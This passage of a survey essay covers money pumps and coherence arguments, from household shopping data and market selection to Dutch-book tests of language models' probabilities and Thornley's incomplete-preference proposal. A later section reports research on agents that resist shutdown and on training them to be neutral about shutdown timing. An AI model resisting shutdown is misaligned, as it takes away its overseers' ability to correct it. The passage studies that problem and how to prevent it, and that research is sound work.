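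Echenique and colleagues grouped the purchases into 26 four-week periods and found that 396 of the 494 households were inconsistent at least once. The typical index was only about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 on an average monthly food bill of $213. Poorer, older, smaller and less educated households had higher indexes.

An exploiter could have found almost all of the inconsistent households without much searching. Comparing pairs of periods was enough to identify 395 of the 396, and checking cycles of three and four periods added only one more. The full set of possible cycles is far larger, about 4.4 × 10²⁵ for 26 periods, and Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues showed in a comment on the paper that finding a household's mean or median index is computationally hard.

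Even so, nobody lost the 6%, and Echenique and colleagues call their arbitrageur fictional. The figure may also overstate the inconsistency, because they used shelf prices and did not know about coupons that a household had but didn't use. According to their statistical test, errors in prices could account for every violation, although the test tends to miss real violations.

They also consider a shopper who follows one utility function on some trips and a different one on others, which is close to a patchwork agent with two patches. Such a shopper can be inconsistent even if prices barely change, but then loses little, even if the two functions differ greatly. If prices move in the right direction, the pump takes an amount that grows with both the size of the price change and the difference between what the two functions would buy. The researchers looked for a seasonal switch of this kind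 by comparing purchases of ice cream with those of all other food. They found no sign of one, since the index averaged 1.52% between summer and winter, less than the 2.16% between winter and spring.

Passing the test would not have shown that a household was coherent either. When the researchers simulated households that divided their budgets at random, only three or four of the 494 were ever inconsistent, so a household with no preferences would usually have passed on those budgets.

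### When sellers compete

An arbitrageur with no rivals can charge whatever the agent will accept. Laibson and Yariv (2007) proved in *Safety in Markets* that competition can remove this power. In their model, consumers may have tastes that change over time and any beliefs about their own future behaviour, but in a competitive equilibrium none of them makes a series of trades that leaves them with strictly less than they started with.

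Suppose, for example, that a man will receive 3 units of food on day 1, 2 on day 2 and 1 on day 3. He cares about later food half as much as about food today. If c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the amounts he eats, he maximises ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃) on day 1 and ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃ on day 2. On day 1 he wants to eat equal amounts on days 2 and 3, but when day 2 comes he wants to eat more that day than on day 3, a change of mind he didn't foresee.

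| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original entitlement | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Single trader, after first trade | 2.91 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| Single trader, after second trade | 2.91 | 1.84 | 0.92 |
| Competing traders, after first trade | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Competing traders, after second trade | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A single trader offers terms that are just good enough for him to accept. After two trades he has less food on every day than he started with, and the trader has kept about a third of a unit. If rival traders have bid the terms down to one unit for one unit, he still changes his plan and reverses it, but he ends up with the same food he started with. His preferences are just as inconsistent as before, but he no longer loses food because of them, so he has one less reason to change.

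The machine-buyer falls outside this theorem because its choices go in a circle even within a single day. Laibson and Yariv assume time-separable preferences, roughly meaning that the satisfaction from each period can be added up, and their consumers rank options consistently on any one day. Rival dealers would still help the machine-buyer if it had a patch for choosing the lowest fee. One dealer would offer the swap for 90 cents, another for 80, and the fee would fall towards the cost of carrying out the swap. If that cost is 40 cents, each lap still wastes $1.20, even though no dealer makes a profit. In an earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) concluded that when trading is costly, such losses are plausible only for people who are wrong about their own future behaviour. The machine-buyer doesn't predict its behaviour at all, so it would be a natural victim.

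Competition doesn't help much if buyers misjudge what they are buying. In *Money Pumps in the Market*, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2008) study people who look at one person who already bought a lottery ticket, and buy one themselves if that person did well. Suppose a ticket costs $8 and pays $10 half the time. It is worth only $5 on average, but half the people who use this rule will happen to look at a winner and buy one. Rubinstein and Spiegler show that traders can exploit such buyers through speculation in an asset with no intrinsic value. According to the abstract of their 2006 working paper, the market limits how large this exploitation can be.

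These results are consistent. The man in the food example understood every offer, so a better offer from a rival protected him. The lottery buyers don't understand the offer, and a rival who sells the same ticket for $7 still takes $2 from each of them on average. A patchwork agent could fail in either way. If it compares prices, competition between sellers can protect it from bad ones, but not from a patch that makes worthless things look valuable.

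What sellers know about the buyer also matters. *Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents* (Gottlieb and Zhang, 2021) describes a setting in which a seller that understands the buyer's inconsistency can be better for the buyer than one that doesn't. The paper analyses contracts between firms and consumers who overvalue the present without realising it. The consumers' losses from this bias shrink towards zero as the contracts get longer, even when the firms have all the bargaining power. But the losses remain if the firms don't know how strong the bias is, or if they can't stop consumers from also signing with another firm.

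### Betting against language models

The largest set of measurements on AI systems concerns beliefs. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, the economists Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 language models for probabilities and calculated how much a bettor could be sure of winning from the answers. The models included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.5 Flash and several open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

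The questions were about stock returns. Andrews and Sarkar picked 50 trading days between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each day, for 100 stock-days in total. They showed the model a stock's last 60 daily returns without naming the company and asked about the next day's return, which they divided by the standard deviation of the previous 60 to get a number z. They used four ranges for z: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or above. These ranges can be combined into 14 events, such as "z is between −1 and 1", not counting the impossible event and the certain one. Each question went to the model in a separate session, as if it came from a different user. Including the variations described below, the study collected 365,100 answers.

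To score a set of answers, Andrews and Sarkar treat each stated probability as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. A bettor can buy or sell tickets at those prices, and a linear program finds the best combination:

maximise t, subject to Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ≥ t for every outcome j, and Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

Here pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, and bᵢ is the number of tickets on it that the bettor buys, or sells if bᵢ is negative. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The sum in the first constraint is the bettor's profit in outcome j, and t is the worst-case profit. The second constraint caps the total stake at 1. The highest possible t is the arbitrage profit, and it is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent.

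In one case, the model gave a probability of 0.4000 that z would fall between −1 and 0, 0.3833 that it would fall between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 that it would fall between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.7833. So the bettor buys a third of a ticket on each of the narrow ranges, for 0.2611 in total, and sells a third of a ticket on the wide range for 0.2722. If z falls between −1 and 1, the bettor collects a third from one of the narrow tickets and pays out a third on the wide one. Otherwise, no ticket pays. Either way, the bettor keeps about 0.0111.

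Andrews and Sarkar also show that the arbitrage profit measures how far the answers are from coherence. It is the smallest amount such that moving each stated probability by no more than that amount can make the whole set coherent. In the example, raising the two lower probabilities by 0.0111 and lowering the highest by the same amount makes them add up.

The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with an average arbitrage profit of 0.002 per unit staked. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with an average profit of 0.199, about 100 times as high, which means that some of its probabilities were off by around 20 percentage points. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, the profit was at least 0.1% of the stake on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 1% on six. Rounding can't explain this, because the models answered to four decimal places.

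The models differed much less in accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). The scores ranged from 0.197 to 0.216. But the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

This differs from what Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) found when they asked 125 academics, nearly all economists, about a screening test for prostate cancer. According to Arkes and colleagues, the correlation between consistency and accuracy in that group was zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. The results may differ because the language models vary widely in general ability, which would affect both scores, whereas the economists were much more alike. If so, making a given model more coherent wouldn't necessarily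 make it more accurate. A forecaster can be perfectly coherent and still be wrong, for example by being certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

In tests on GPT-OSS-120B only, Andrews and Sarkar found that how they asked the questions had a large effect on incoherence. In some versions, they added a note from the person asking that should not have affected the forecast. Incoherence rose when the person mentioned having had coffee that morning or a phone battery at 70%. It rose most when the note expressed optimism about the stock or a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Some of these details increased the arbitrage profit about tenfold. Adding genuine information, in this case the company's name and a news headline, also increased incoherence. Questions that linked two stocks or two days produced more incoherence than the same number of questions with looser connections.

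The stability of the answers may be the most useful finding for an exploiter. When the researchers asked GPT-OSS-120B the same question five times, all five answers were identical in 95% of cases, so averaging over repeated answers helped only a little. The incoherence came mostly from stable answers that contradicted each other. In the estimate above, that keeps p high and makes a pattern found in one copy usable against the others. The arbitrage profit fell almost to zero when the model saw all 14 questions at once, which let it make its answers agree in a way it couldn't across separate sessions. Andrews and Sarkar suggest using the linear program as a training signal to reduce the incoherence.

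Nobody bet against these models, and the 0.002 and 0.199 measure inconsistency, not earnings. A real bettor would also have to pay to trade, and a charge of half a percent of the stake would wipe out the profit from GPT-OSS-120B on about 85 of the 100 stock-days, though it would hardly reduce the profit from Mistral Small 3.2. The study tested probabilities, not preferences, and all its questions concerned stock returns. The ranking of the models might also change with different prompts.

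## Avoiding exploitation without a utility function

An agent that keeps losing money to dealers could stop the losses by settling on a single ranking of everything it might own, which would bring it closer to having a utility function. It could also leave its preferences as they are and add a rule that blocks the losing trades. If such rules work, exploitation gives an agent built from many heuristics a reason to add another heuristic, but not necessarily a reason to become coherent.

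In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), published under the name EJT, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed a rule of this kind for agents whose preferences violate completeness. He thinks it defeats the usual argument for expecting advanced AI to maximise expected utility.

### What the theorems establish

Many writers on AI have cited mathematical theorems to claim that any agent that can't be represented as a maximiser is liable to pursue dominated strategies. Thornley went through these theorems and found that none of them implies this.

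Losses do not appear in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem or in Savage's theorem, which is similar but derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences instead of taking them as given. Dutch book arguments do concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain only beliefs.

The complete class theorem comes closest. It concerns policies for choosing an action after making an observation. One policy dominates another if it does better in some circumstances and worse in none. According to the theorem, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities that gives every possible circumstance a positive chance.

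Suppose a farmer can choose among three policies. The first scores 8 in a wet year and 2 in a dry one, the second scores 2 in a wet year and 8 in a dry one, and the third scores 6 in both. The third is best if wet and dry years are equally likely, because the other two average 5. It also dominates a policy that scores 5 in wet years and 4 in dry ones, so that policy is never the best choice, whatever the probabilities.

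Each result in this example is a number on a single scale, so the farmer must already be able to compare any two results. The proof depends on this because it treats each policy as a list of scores. It finds a flat surface that separates the available policies from the ones that would beat the chosen policy, and calculates the probabilities from the slope of that surface. If the farmer's preferences are incomplete, there is no single list of scores to start from. The theorem therefore assumes completeness and transitivity, which are a large part of what coherence arguments are supposed to establish.

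Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, objected that these are real theorems and clearly relevant to coherence. He compared Thornley's title to claiming that no impossibility theorems about voting exist because their assumptions might not hold. He thought completeness was a reasonable assumption and asked for an example of a powerful, economically useful system that lacks it. Thornley replied that people can define "coherence theorem" however they like. On a looser definition such theorems exist, but they don't support the prediction about AI unless someone also shows that advanced AI will have complete preferences.

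Another commenter suggested three reasons a capable system might lack complete preferences. Working them out might take too much computation, the system might learn its values from humans whose preferences are incomplete, or its developers might train it to fall back on a default action in unfamiliar situations. The last of these is a patch in the sense used here.

### A pump for incomplete preferences

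Completeness rules out preferential gaps. In Thornley's example, a person has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and might still have none if a dollar were added to the egg. If the person were merely indifferent, as between two pots of $10, they would prefer whichever option came with an extra dollar.

A second machine-buyer prefers machine A to machine B only if A is at least as good on both running cost and quality and better on at least one. It is called the unanimous buyer here because it has no preference when one machine is cheaper to run and the other is of higher quality.

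| Machine | Running cost | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 3 |
| A− | 105 | 3 |
| A+ | 95 | 3 |
| B | 115 | 4 |

The unanimous buyer prefers A to A− because A is just as good and cheaper to run. It has no preference between B and either of them, because B is better but costs more. Improving A to A+ still doesn't make the buyer prefer it to B, so the buyer has a gap in its preferences and is not indifferent between A and B.

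Some critics of Thornley expect an advanced AI to work out which option it values more by thinking harder. Thinking harder would help if the buyer had a further goal that both cost and quality served. But if it cares only about cost and quality, and nothing in it sets an exchange rate between them, there may be no fact about which option it values more.

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a pump for such preferences in 1997. A dealer offers the buyer B in exchange for A, and then A− in exchange for B. The buyer has no preference against either swap, so it may accept both and end up with A− when it could have kept A.

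Under Thornley's policy, an agent never chooses an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. The unanimous buyer turned down A when it took B, and it prefers A to A−, so it keeps B instead of trading it for A−. Keeping B doesn't violate any of its preferences, since it never preferred A− to B.

He proves that for a broad class of agents, the policy never requires the agent to act against a strict preference. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance what trades it will be offered, and that it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones. Suppose the agent turns down A to reach a choice between C and D. Because it looked ahead, it would have done this only if at least one of C and D was no worse than A. If C is worse than A, the policy rules it out and requires D. This would go against the agent's preferences only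 if it preferred C to D. But then, by transitivity, it would also prefer A to D. Both options would be worse than A, so the agent would never have turned down A.

Yudkowsky replied under the essay that a dealer could swap goods the agent can't compare, choosing whichever direction completes a money pump, and the agent would have no reason to object. He argued that this, together with the complete class theorem, would amount to a coherence theorem. Thornley answered that the policy gives the agent a reason to object. Yudkowsky also asked for an example of something powerful that isn't dominated and can't be viewed as a maximiser. Without one, he said, the claim was no better than pointing out that a rock has no preferences. Thornley thought a rock counts as indifferent between everything, so its preferences are complete. The agent in his example can be as powerful as anyone likes, provided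 it has preferences like those over A, A− and B.

The original policy has a flaw when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose an agent turns down $50 for an even chance of $200 or nothing, and wins nothing. Someone then offers it $45. Under the policy it should refuse, because $45 is less than the $50 it turned down. After a commenter pointed out this kind of case, Thornley limited the policy to choices between which no uncertainty has been resolved. That fixes the example, but agents learn new things all the time, so unless the policy also specifies which information is relevant, any trivial discovery between two offers could remove the protection against exploitation.

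### Why cycles are harder to protect

The original machine-buyer prefers Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z. Suppose its designer puts Thornley's policy at the top of its list of patches. The agent starts with X and pays $1 for Y. When the dealer offers Z, the agent refuses, because it has turned down X and prefers X to Z. The pump stops after $1, but the policy has kept the agent from getting Z, which it prefers to Y. Thornley's proof doesn't apply, because the agent's strict preferences aren't transitive.

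The machine the agent ends up with also depends on the one it started with. If it starts with X it stops at Y, if it starts with Y it stops at Z, and if it starts with Z it stops at X. The policy breaks down if the dealer shows the agent all three machines at once. Suppose the agent takes Y and so turns down Z, which it prefers. If the dealer then offers X, the policy requires the agent to give up Y for X, although it prefers Y. It has now turned down all three machines, and since each is worse than one of the others, the policy forbids every choice.

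Incomplete preferences are therefore easier to protect from exploitation than cyclic ones. The unanimous buyer can follow the policy without giving up anything it prefers, but the machine-buyer has to act against at least one of its patches.

Gaps can also cause trouble if they aren't transitive. A commenter described an agent that prefers P to Q and Q to R but has a gap between P and R. It might choose R over P, pay a penny to swap R for Q, and pay another to swap Q for P. It would end up with P but two cents poorer than if it had taken P at the start. An agent that knew about the later offers would foresee this and take P immediately. It would even pay a penny for P, although without the later offers it might have accepted R for free, so it pays to avoid having more options.

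Thornley was inclined to call this behaviour irrational, but noted that it isn't a dominated strategy. He also said he had become less sure that advanced AI would know what it will be offered later. If it doesn't, the two-cent pump works and gives some reason to expect advanced AI to have transitive preferences. This concession is significant for the machine-buyer, which doesn't look ahead at all.

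### Gustafsson's stronger pump

The unanimous buyer may be exploited by Chang's money pump, but its preferences don't force it to make the losing trades. Gustafsson has a stronger version in which an agent with incomplete preferences must either take the loss or violate a requirement of rationality.

Gustafsson's argument starts from the second swap in Chang's pump, where the agent chooses between B and A−. He claims that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point, a principle he calls decision-tree separability. A is no longer available, and the agent doesn't prefer B to A−, so taking A− can't be irrational. But taking B and then A− is irrational as a sequence, because it leaves the agent worse off than keeping A. Gustafsson also holds that an irrational sequence must contain at least one irrational choice. So the mistake must have been giving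 up A, and an agent should never trade A for a choice between B and A−. He uses this requirement to build the stronger pump.

Thornley's policy violates separability because it makes the choice between B and A− depend on what the agent turned down earlier. Thornley points out that Gustafsson is arguing about what rationality requires, while the prediction about AI depends on what advanced systems will do. For the prediction to hold, these systems would have to ignore their past choices even when considering them would prevent a loss, and Thornley sees little reason to expect that.

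A commenter also found Gustafsson's requirement implausible in itself. Suppose somebody has no preference between an apple and a banana. They can take the banana now, or wait and choose between the apple and a slightly worse banana. Under the requirement, they must take the banana now because they might later pick the worse one, even though they could wait and take the apple.

Separability describes simple patchwork agents better than the agents Thornley has in mind. The machine-buyer's patches respond only to the current offer, so its choices can't depend on the past. Thornley's policy would be another patch, but its trigger would have to include the agent's history, so the agent would need to remember what it had turned down. One commenter argued that storing and checking this history uses resources, and that the same memory might be more useful for something else. A dealer could also defeat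 the policy by making the second offer to a copy of the agent that has no record of the first.

### Subagents with vetoes

In "Why Subagents?", John Wentworth suggested treating an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee in which every member has a veto. The unanimous buyer has two members, one who cares only about running cost and one who cares only about quality. The buyer trades only when it strictly prefers the offer to what it has.

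This rule stops Chang's pump at the first step, because the cost member vetoes B even though the quality member favours it. But the rule can also make the committee miss a better machine. Suppose the dealer will swap A for B and then B for A+, which is just as good as A and cheaper to run. The committee vetoes the first swap and keeps A, although it could have had A+. Thornley calls this a single-sweetening money pump. The dealer gains nothing from it, but the committee has still pursued a dominated strategy.

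Read literally, Thornley's policy doesn't fully solve this problem. It stops the agent from choosing something worse than an option it has already turned down, but an agent that stays with A hasn't yet turned down A+. A safer rule would compare whole plans and exclude any whose result is worse than that of another available plan. Sami Petersen has formalized such a rule and argues that agents with incomplete preferences can follow it without pursuing dominated strategies. For the unanimous buyer, the rule excludes keeping A when A+ is available and ending with A− when A is available.

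In "Why Not Subagents?" (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell argued that a committee would have an incentive to complete its preferences. Its members could make contracts in which each gives up its veto in some situations in exchange for the other giving up its veto in different ones.

Suppose the unanimous buyer has B, with a running cost of $115 and a quality of 4. A dealer will toss a coin and offer either a machine with a running cost of $95 and a quality of 3, or one with a running cost of $120 and a quality of 6. The quality member would veto the first and the cost member would veto the second. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever machine comes up, both gain on average, because the expected running cost falls to $107.50 and the expected quality rises to 4.5. A buyer with a single utility function would also accept either machine if it valued a point of quality at between $2.50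 and $20. Further agreements could narrow that range until the committee acted as if it had a single utility function.

The argument is strongest for members that already maximise expected values, foresee the possible offers and can bind themselves. Even then, one agreement leaves the buyer's preferences incomplete. An agent that compares whole plans would rule out refusing both machines, but it could still accept both, only the cheaper one or only the better one. The argument is weaker for simple patches. The machine-buyer's Patch 1 picks the cheaper machine when the difference is large enough, but it doesn't try to reduce expected costs, so it has nothing to gain from a contract. In the comments on Thornley's essay, a defender of shard theory said that shards start out much more like reflexes than like utility maximisers, and expected some pressure towards coherence as they become more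 sophisticated.

### Does the protected agent end up with a utility function anyway?

Thornley's policy gradually rules out more of an agent's options as it makes choices. If the agent chooses A over B, it will then refuse anything worse than B, so it acts as though it preferred A to every slightly worse version of B. To an observer, its preferences may seem to be becoming complete. Thornley accepts that after enough varied decisions, the agent would have to act as if its preferences were complete. But he thinks this might take a very long time or never happen, because each choice leaves many gaps in its preferences. The agent could still choose either option when offered A and B, or A and an improved version of B.

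How quickly the gaps close depends on whether the results of the agent's choices are added together. Suppose the unanimous buyer needs two machines and cares about their total running cost and total quality. For the first, it chooses A over B, refusing to pay $15 for an extra point of quality. For the second, it chooses a machine with a running cost of $130 and a quality of 5 over one with a running cost of $110 and a quality of 4, paying $20 for the extra point. Neither choice goes against its preferences, but together they give it 8 points of quality for $230, when B and the cheaper second machine would have given it 8 points for $225.

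A buyer that planned both purchases together would avoid this. If it planned many purchases, each offering one more point at some price, it would have to buy the cheapest points first. Its choices would then fit some maximum price per point, like the spending of Yudkowsky's hospital administrator. But the buyer could pick almost any maximum, and it might use a different one for a later batch of unforeseen purchases. So an agent that plans many trade-offs together is under much more pressure to act like a maximiser than one that handles them one at a time.

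One of Thornley's commenters suggested that such an agent could also be described as picking a utility function at random at the start and then maximising it. For the unanimous buyer, each possible price per point gives one utility function, and the buyer prefers one machine to another when all of these functions agree. Thornley said that this roughly matched an existing theorem. Economists have proved several results that represent incomplete preferences with a set of utility functions rather than one. On this description, the agent is still orderly, but an observer who knows its preferences can't tell from them which function it will act on.

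Petersen calls the worry that a protective rule will make incomplete preferences behave like complete ones "trammelling". The worry is unfounded in the simple case where the agent knows every offer and no chance is involved. The agent can then aim for any final outcome that no other available outcome beats, so the preference gaps between those outcomes remain. The coin-toss example is harder because the agent has to choose a plan before it knows which offer will come. A critic of Thornley argued that an agent facing many chance events would have to complete its preferences in advance or risk a dominated strategy. Thornley replied that agents with complete preferences can also end up with something worse than they would have got by choosing differently. That can happen through bad luck, but better planning would have prevented the loss in the two-machine example.

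Adam Bales examined the broader argument in "Will AI avoid exploitation?" (2025) and concluded that an advanced AI doesn't have to act as if it maximised expected utility to avoid exploitation. He also concluded that seeing where the argument fails helps clarify how to model such systems. Neither his conclusion nor Thornley's rules out AI becoming a maximiser for some other reason.

### Training agents to have incomplete preferences

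Thornley is interested in preferential gaps partly because they might help keep AI agents from resisting shutdown. He has proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if it keeps running will try to prevent its shutdown. He proposes training agents to have no preference between being shut down earlier and later, while still preferring good work to bad work within any given lifespan. Such an agent shouldn't be willing to give anything up to hasten or delay its shutdown.

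The most recent test of this idea comes from Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. They trained small game-playing agents and four open-weight language models with a reward that makes repetition less attractive. The agent faces the same situation many times in a row, and its reward each time is

λ^(n − (i−1)/k) × c/m.

Here c is the agent's score, m is the highest score possible for the lifespan it chose, i is the number of the current round, k is the number of available lifespans, and n is how many times the agent has already chosen this lifespan. λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent has chosen the longer of two lifespans in three of the first four rounds. In the fifth round, the agent can earn at most 0.9 with the longer lifespan and about 1.11 with the shorter. Over many rounds, the agent does best by mixing the two and working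 well in both.

Cullen and colleagues measure how evenly the agent mixes between lifespans by the entropy of its choices, which they call neutrality. With two lifespans, neutrality is 0 if the agent always picks the same one and 1 if it picks each half the time. A steady 70–30 split scores about 0.88. They also measure usefulness, the share of the available score that the agent achieves given the lifespan it chose.

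The language models had to choose both a shutdown time and how well to do a task. In one training example, the better work scored 5 out of 10 with an early shutdown and 9 with a late one. On 500 new prompts about other kinds of tasks, the trained models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 for neutrality, while models trained with an ordinary reward scored at most 0.06. Usefulness stayed at 0.99 or higher. The trained models still chose at random between shutdown times when one allowed a much better score, so their behaviour looks more like a preferential gap than indifference.

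In a harder test, models could give up some of their score to influence when they were shut down. In one example, a model had a 65% chance of an early shutdown, with work scoring 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, with work scoring 9. It could raise the chance of a late shutdown to 75%, but its work would then score only 1 if shutdown came early and 7 if it came late. This trade raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5 but lowers the score for each lifespan, so an agent with no preference between lifespans should refuse it. Models trained with the new reward accepted such trades less often than models given ordinary training, by 5 to 20 percentage points depending on the model. In a follow-up where the trade brought only a small benefit, the difference was 17 to 27 points. This is evidence that the training carries over to a new kind of choice, though the smallest effect is modest.

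These figures come from a version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* updated on 7 October 2026. The earlier version used Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the researchers found that the order of the options partly explained some of its language-model results. For example, a model that always picks the first option can seem to have no preference between shutdown times if the order varies. They repeated the experiments with larger models and randomised the order.

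The game-playing agents moved around a grid collecting coins, and could press a button to delay shutdown. With the new reward, they scored about 0.75 for neutrality on unfamiliar grids, compared with zero for agents with an ordinary reward. They were also 11% or 17% more useful, depending on the training algorithm. The ordinary agents did better on the grids they had trained on, so the new reward seems to have helped the agents generalise. Thornley and colleagues had earlier obtained neutral and useful behaviour from simpler agents in similar grids (*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, 2025).

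In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) objects that this training can reduce an agent's performance. He describes a grid where the game lasts two moves unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button to collect more coins, while a neutral agent does so only half the time. Adding more coins that take longer to reach can make the neutral agent's shortfall arbitrarily large. The neutral agent still gets the maximum usefulness score, because that measure compares it only with agents that had the same lifespan. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that expected score would be closer to the everyday meaning of usefulness, but an agent that maximised expected score would prefer longer lifespans and might resist shutdown.

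The neutral agent doesn't prefer the longer game, so it has lost nothing by its own standards, but its owner, who wants coins, has lost some. Thorstad thinks that whether this loss is worth accepting depends on how likely dangerous resistance to shutdown is, and he argues that the existing case for expecting such resistance needs further assumptions and evidence. An owner who agreed with him might retrain the agent to prefer longer games, even though no dealer could exploit it before the retraining.

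## Competition and natural selection: whether consistent agents win

An inconsistent agent can disappear even if nobody exploits or retrains it. If it wastes money, a rival that wastes less may grow faster and eventually replace it.

### What selection acts on

Selection depends on whatever determines how common each kind of agent becomes. For animals this is survival and number of offspring, for firms it is profit, and for traders it is wealth. Consistency affects selection only where it changes one of these.

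Suppose the machine-buyer competes with a buyer that always takes the better machine. Each swap costs $1 for delivery, and the better machines are worth their running costs. While X, Y and Z are all on sale, the machine-buyer keeps paying for deliveries, but its rival stops at Z and gets richer. If Z goes off the market, both buyers settle on Y, and the machine-buyer no longer does worse than its rival, even though it is as inconsistent as before.

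The economist Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that firms survive by making profits, whatever reasoning or motive led to them. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, quote his comparison with a race, which the fastest runner wins even if all the runners are loafing. An agent built from many heuristics can therefore win if its rivals are worse, and selection can't favour coherent agents if the population doesn't contain any.

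### Two traders and a repeated bet

*The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) uses a simple model to show how wealth moves between traders with different beliefs. In each period, either A or B happens, and a ticket on either event pays $1 if that event happens. All traders reinvest the same share of their wealth and divide it between the two kinds of ticket. The price of a ticket on A then equals the average share of wealth that traders stake on A, weighted by their wealth.

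Suppose A has a probability of 0.6. Ann stakes 60% of her money on A and 40% on B, while Ben splits his equally. If each starts by staking $100, tickets on A cost 55 cents and tickets on B cost 45 cents. When A happens, Ann gets $109.09 and Ben gets $90.91. When B happens, Ann gets $88.89 and Ben gets $111.11. Each A multiplies the ratio of Ann's wealth to Ben's by 1.2, and each B multiplies it by 0.8. These factors stay the same as prices change, because both traders pay the same prices.

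The logarithm of the ratio grows on average by

0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020

per period. If A happens 60 times in 100 periods, Ann ends up with about 7.5 times as much money as Ben. There is still about an 18% chance that Ben is ahead after 100 periods. After 1,000 periods that chance is below one in a thousand, and Ann typically has over 500 million times as much.

Ann doesn't need to know probability theory. If she copied the 60–40 split from a successful neighbour, she does exactly as well as somebody who calculated it. Ben's beliefs are just as coherent as hers, and he loses only because his are less accurate.

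Inconsistency can also cost a trader money in this model. Carl stakes 70% on A in odd periods and 50% in even ones. His average stake is right, but he falls behind Ann by about 0.021 per period on the same logarithmic scale, slightly more than Ben does. If Carl switched between 61% and 59% instead, he would lose only about 0.0002 per period, and Ann's wealth would take about 3,300 periods to double relative to his. The loss grows roughly with the square of the error, so competition removes large inconsistencies much faster than small ones.

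Some coherent traders do far worse than Carl. Dora has accurate beliefs, maximises her expected wealth, and has too little money to affect prices. As long as a ticket on A costs less than 60 cents, she stakes everything on A, and she goes bankrupt the first time B happens. Her preferences satisfy all four axioms, but long-run survival depends on the average growth of the logarithm of wealth, which she does not maximise.

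### When accurate traders take over

Ann and Ben save at the same fixed rate, but real traders choose how much to save. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, studied traders who make this choice and share the same discount factor, the weight they give to the next period's consumption relative to this period's. He found that those who predict accurately prosper most and drive the others out of the market.

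In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) proved a more general result for complete markets, in which traders can bet on every possible future event. Whether a trader survives in these markets depends only on the trader's discount factor and beliefs, and not on attitudes to risk, provided that traders are so averse to ruin that they never risk ending up with nothing, a condition that excludes Dora.

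The reason is that traders sell whatever they consider worthless. Ben is sure that A will happen about half the time in the long run, so he is willing to give up all his wealth in futures where A happens 60% of the time in exchange for more in futures where it happens half the time. Complete markets let him make that trade. But A actually happens 60% of the time, so he has traded away his wealth in the future that occurs.

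Patience can make up for bad beliefs. In Blume and Easley's model, the traders who survive have the highest value of

ln β − Σ p ln(p/q),

where β is the trader's discount factor, p is the true probability of each event and q is the probability that the trader gives it. The sum measures how far the beliefs are from the truth. It is zero for Ann and about 0.020 for Ben, so Ben can overcome his disadvantage with a discount factor about 2% higher than hers. If Ann's is 0.95 and Ben's is 0.97, Ben survives and Ann's wealth shrinks towards zero. The price of a ticket on A then settles at 50 cents, although the ticket is worth 60.

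These results come closest to showing selection for coherence in the case of learning. Blume and Easley found that, all else equal, the market favours traders who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, as long as they initially considered the truth possible. But a trader who reached the same probabilities by another method would do just as well.

In incomplete markets, accurate traders may not survive even if everyone is equally patient. Suppose some traders are irrationally optimistic about an asset and push up its price. A trader with accurate beliefs may respond by spending more now and saving less. This is the best choice by that trader's own standards, but the optimists save more and eventually own everything. Blume and Easley also describe a model by Dutta and Radner in which firms that maximise the expected value of their dividends are bound to go bankrupt eventually. The firms pay out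 whatever they hold above a certain amount, and a long enough run of losses uses up the rest.

These theorems are mathematically solid, but they give only limited support to the prediction that competition produces maximisers. They show that, under demanding conditions, markets can remove traders with inaccurate beliefs, and that coherence doesn't protect a trader who aims at something other than long-run growth.

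### Why a well-adapted animal might choose in a circle

Biologists have found cases where an animal that maximises its chances of survival or its food intake should make intransitive choices. *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007) attributes the effect to options that the animal doesn't choose, which can serve as insurance against a run of bad luck.

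In a small example, an animal needs one meal within two days and can visit one place a day. After it has eaten, it is safe. The hedge has no predators, but the animal finds food there only 20% of the time. At the field, it has an 80% chance of escaping predators and, if it does, a 50% chance of finding food. The stream has the same risk from predators but always has food. Only two of the three places are available, and they are the same two on both days.

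| Places available | Best chance if still hungry on day 2 | Overall survival, by first choice | Best first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge and field | 40%, at the field | Hedge 52%, field 56% | Field |
| Field and stream | 80%, at the stream | Field 72%, stream 80% | Stream |
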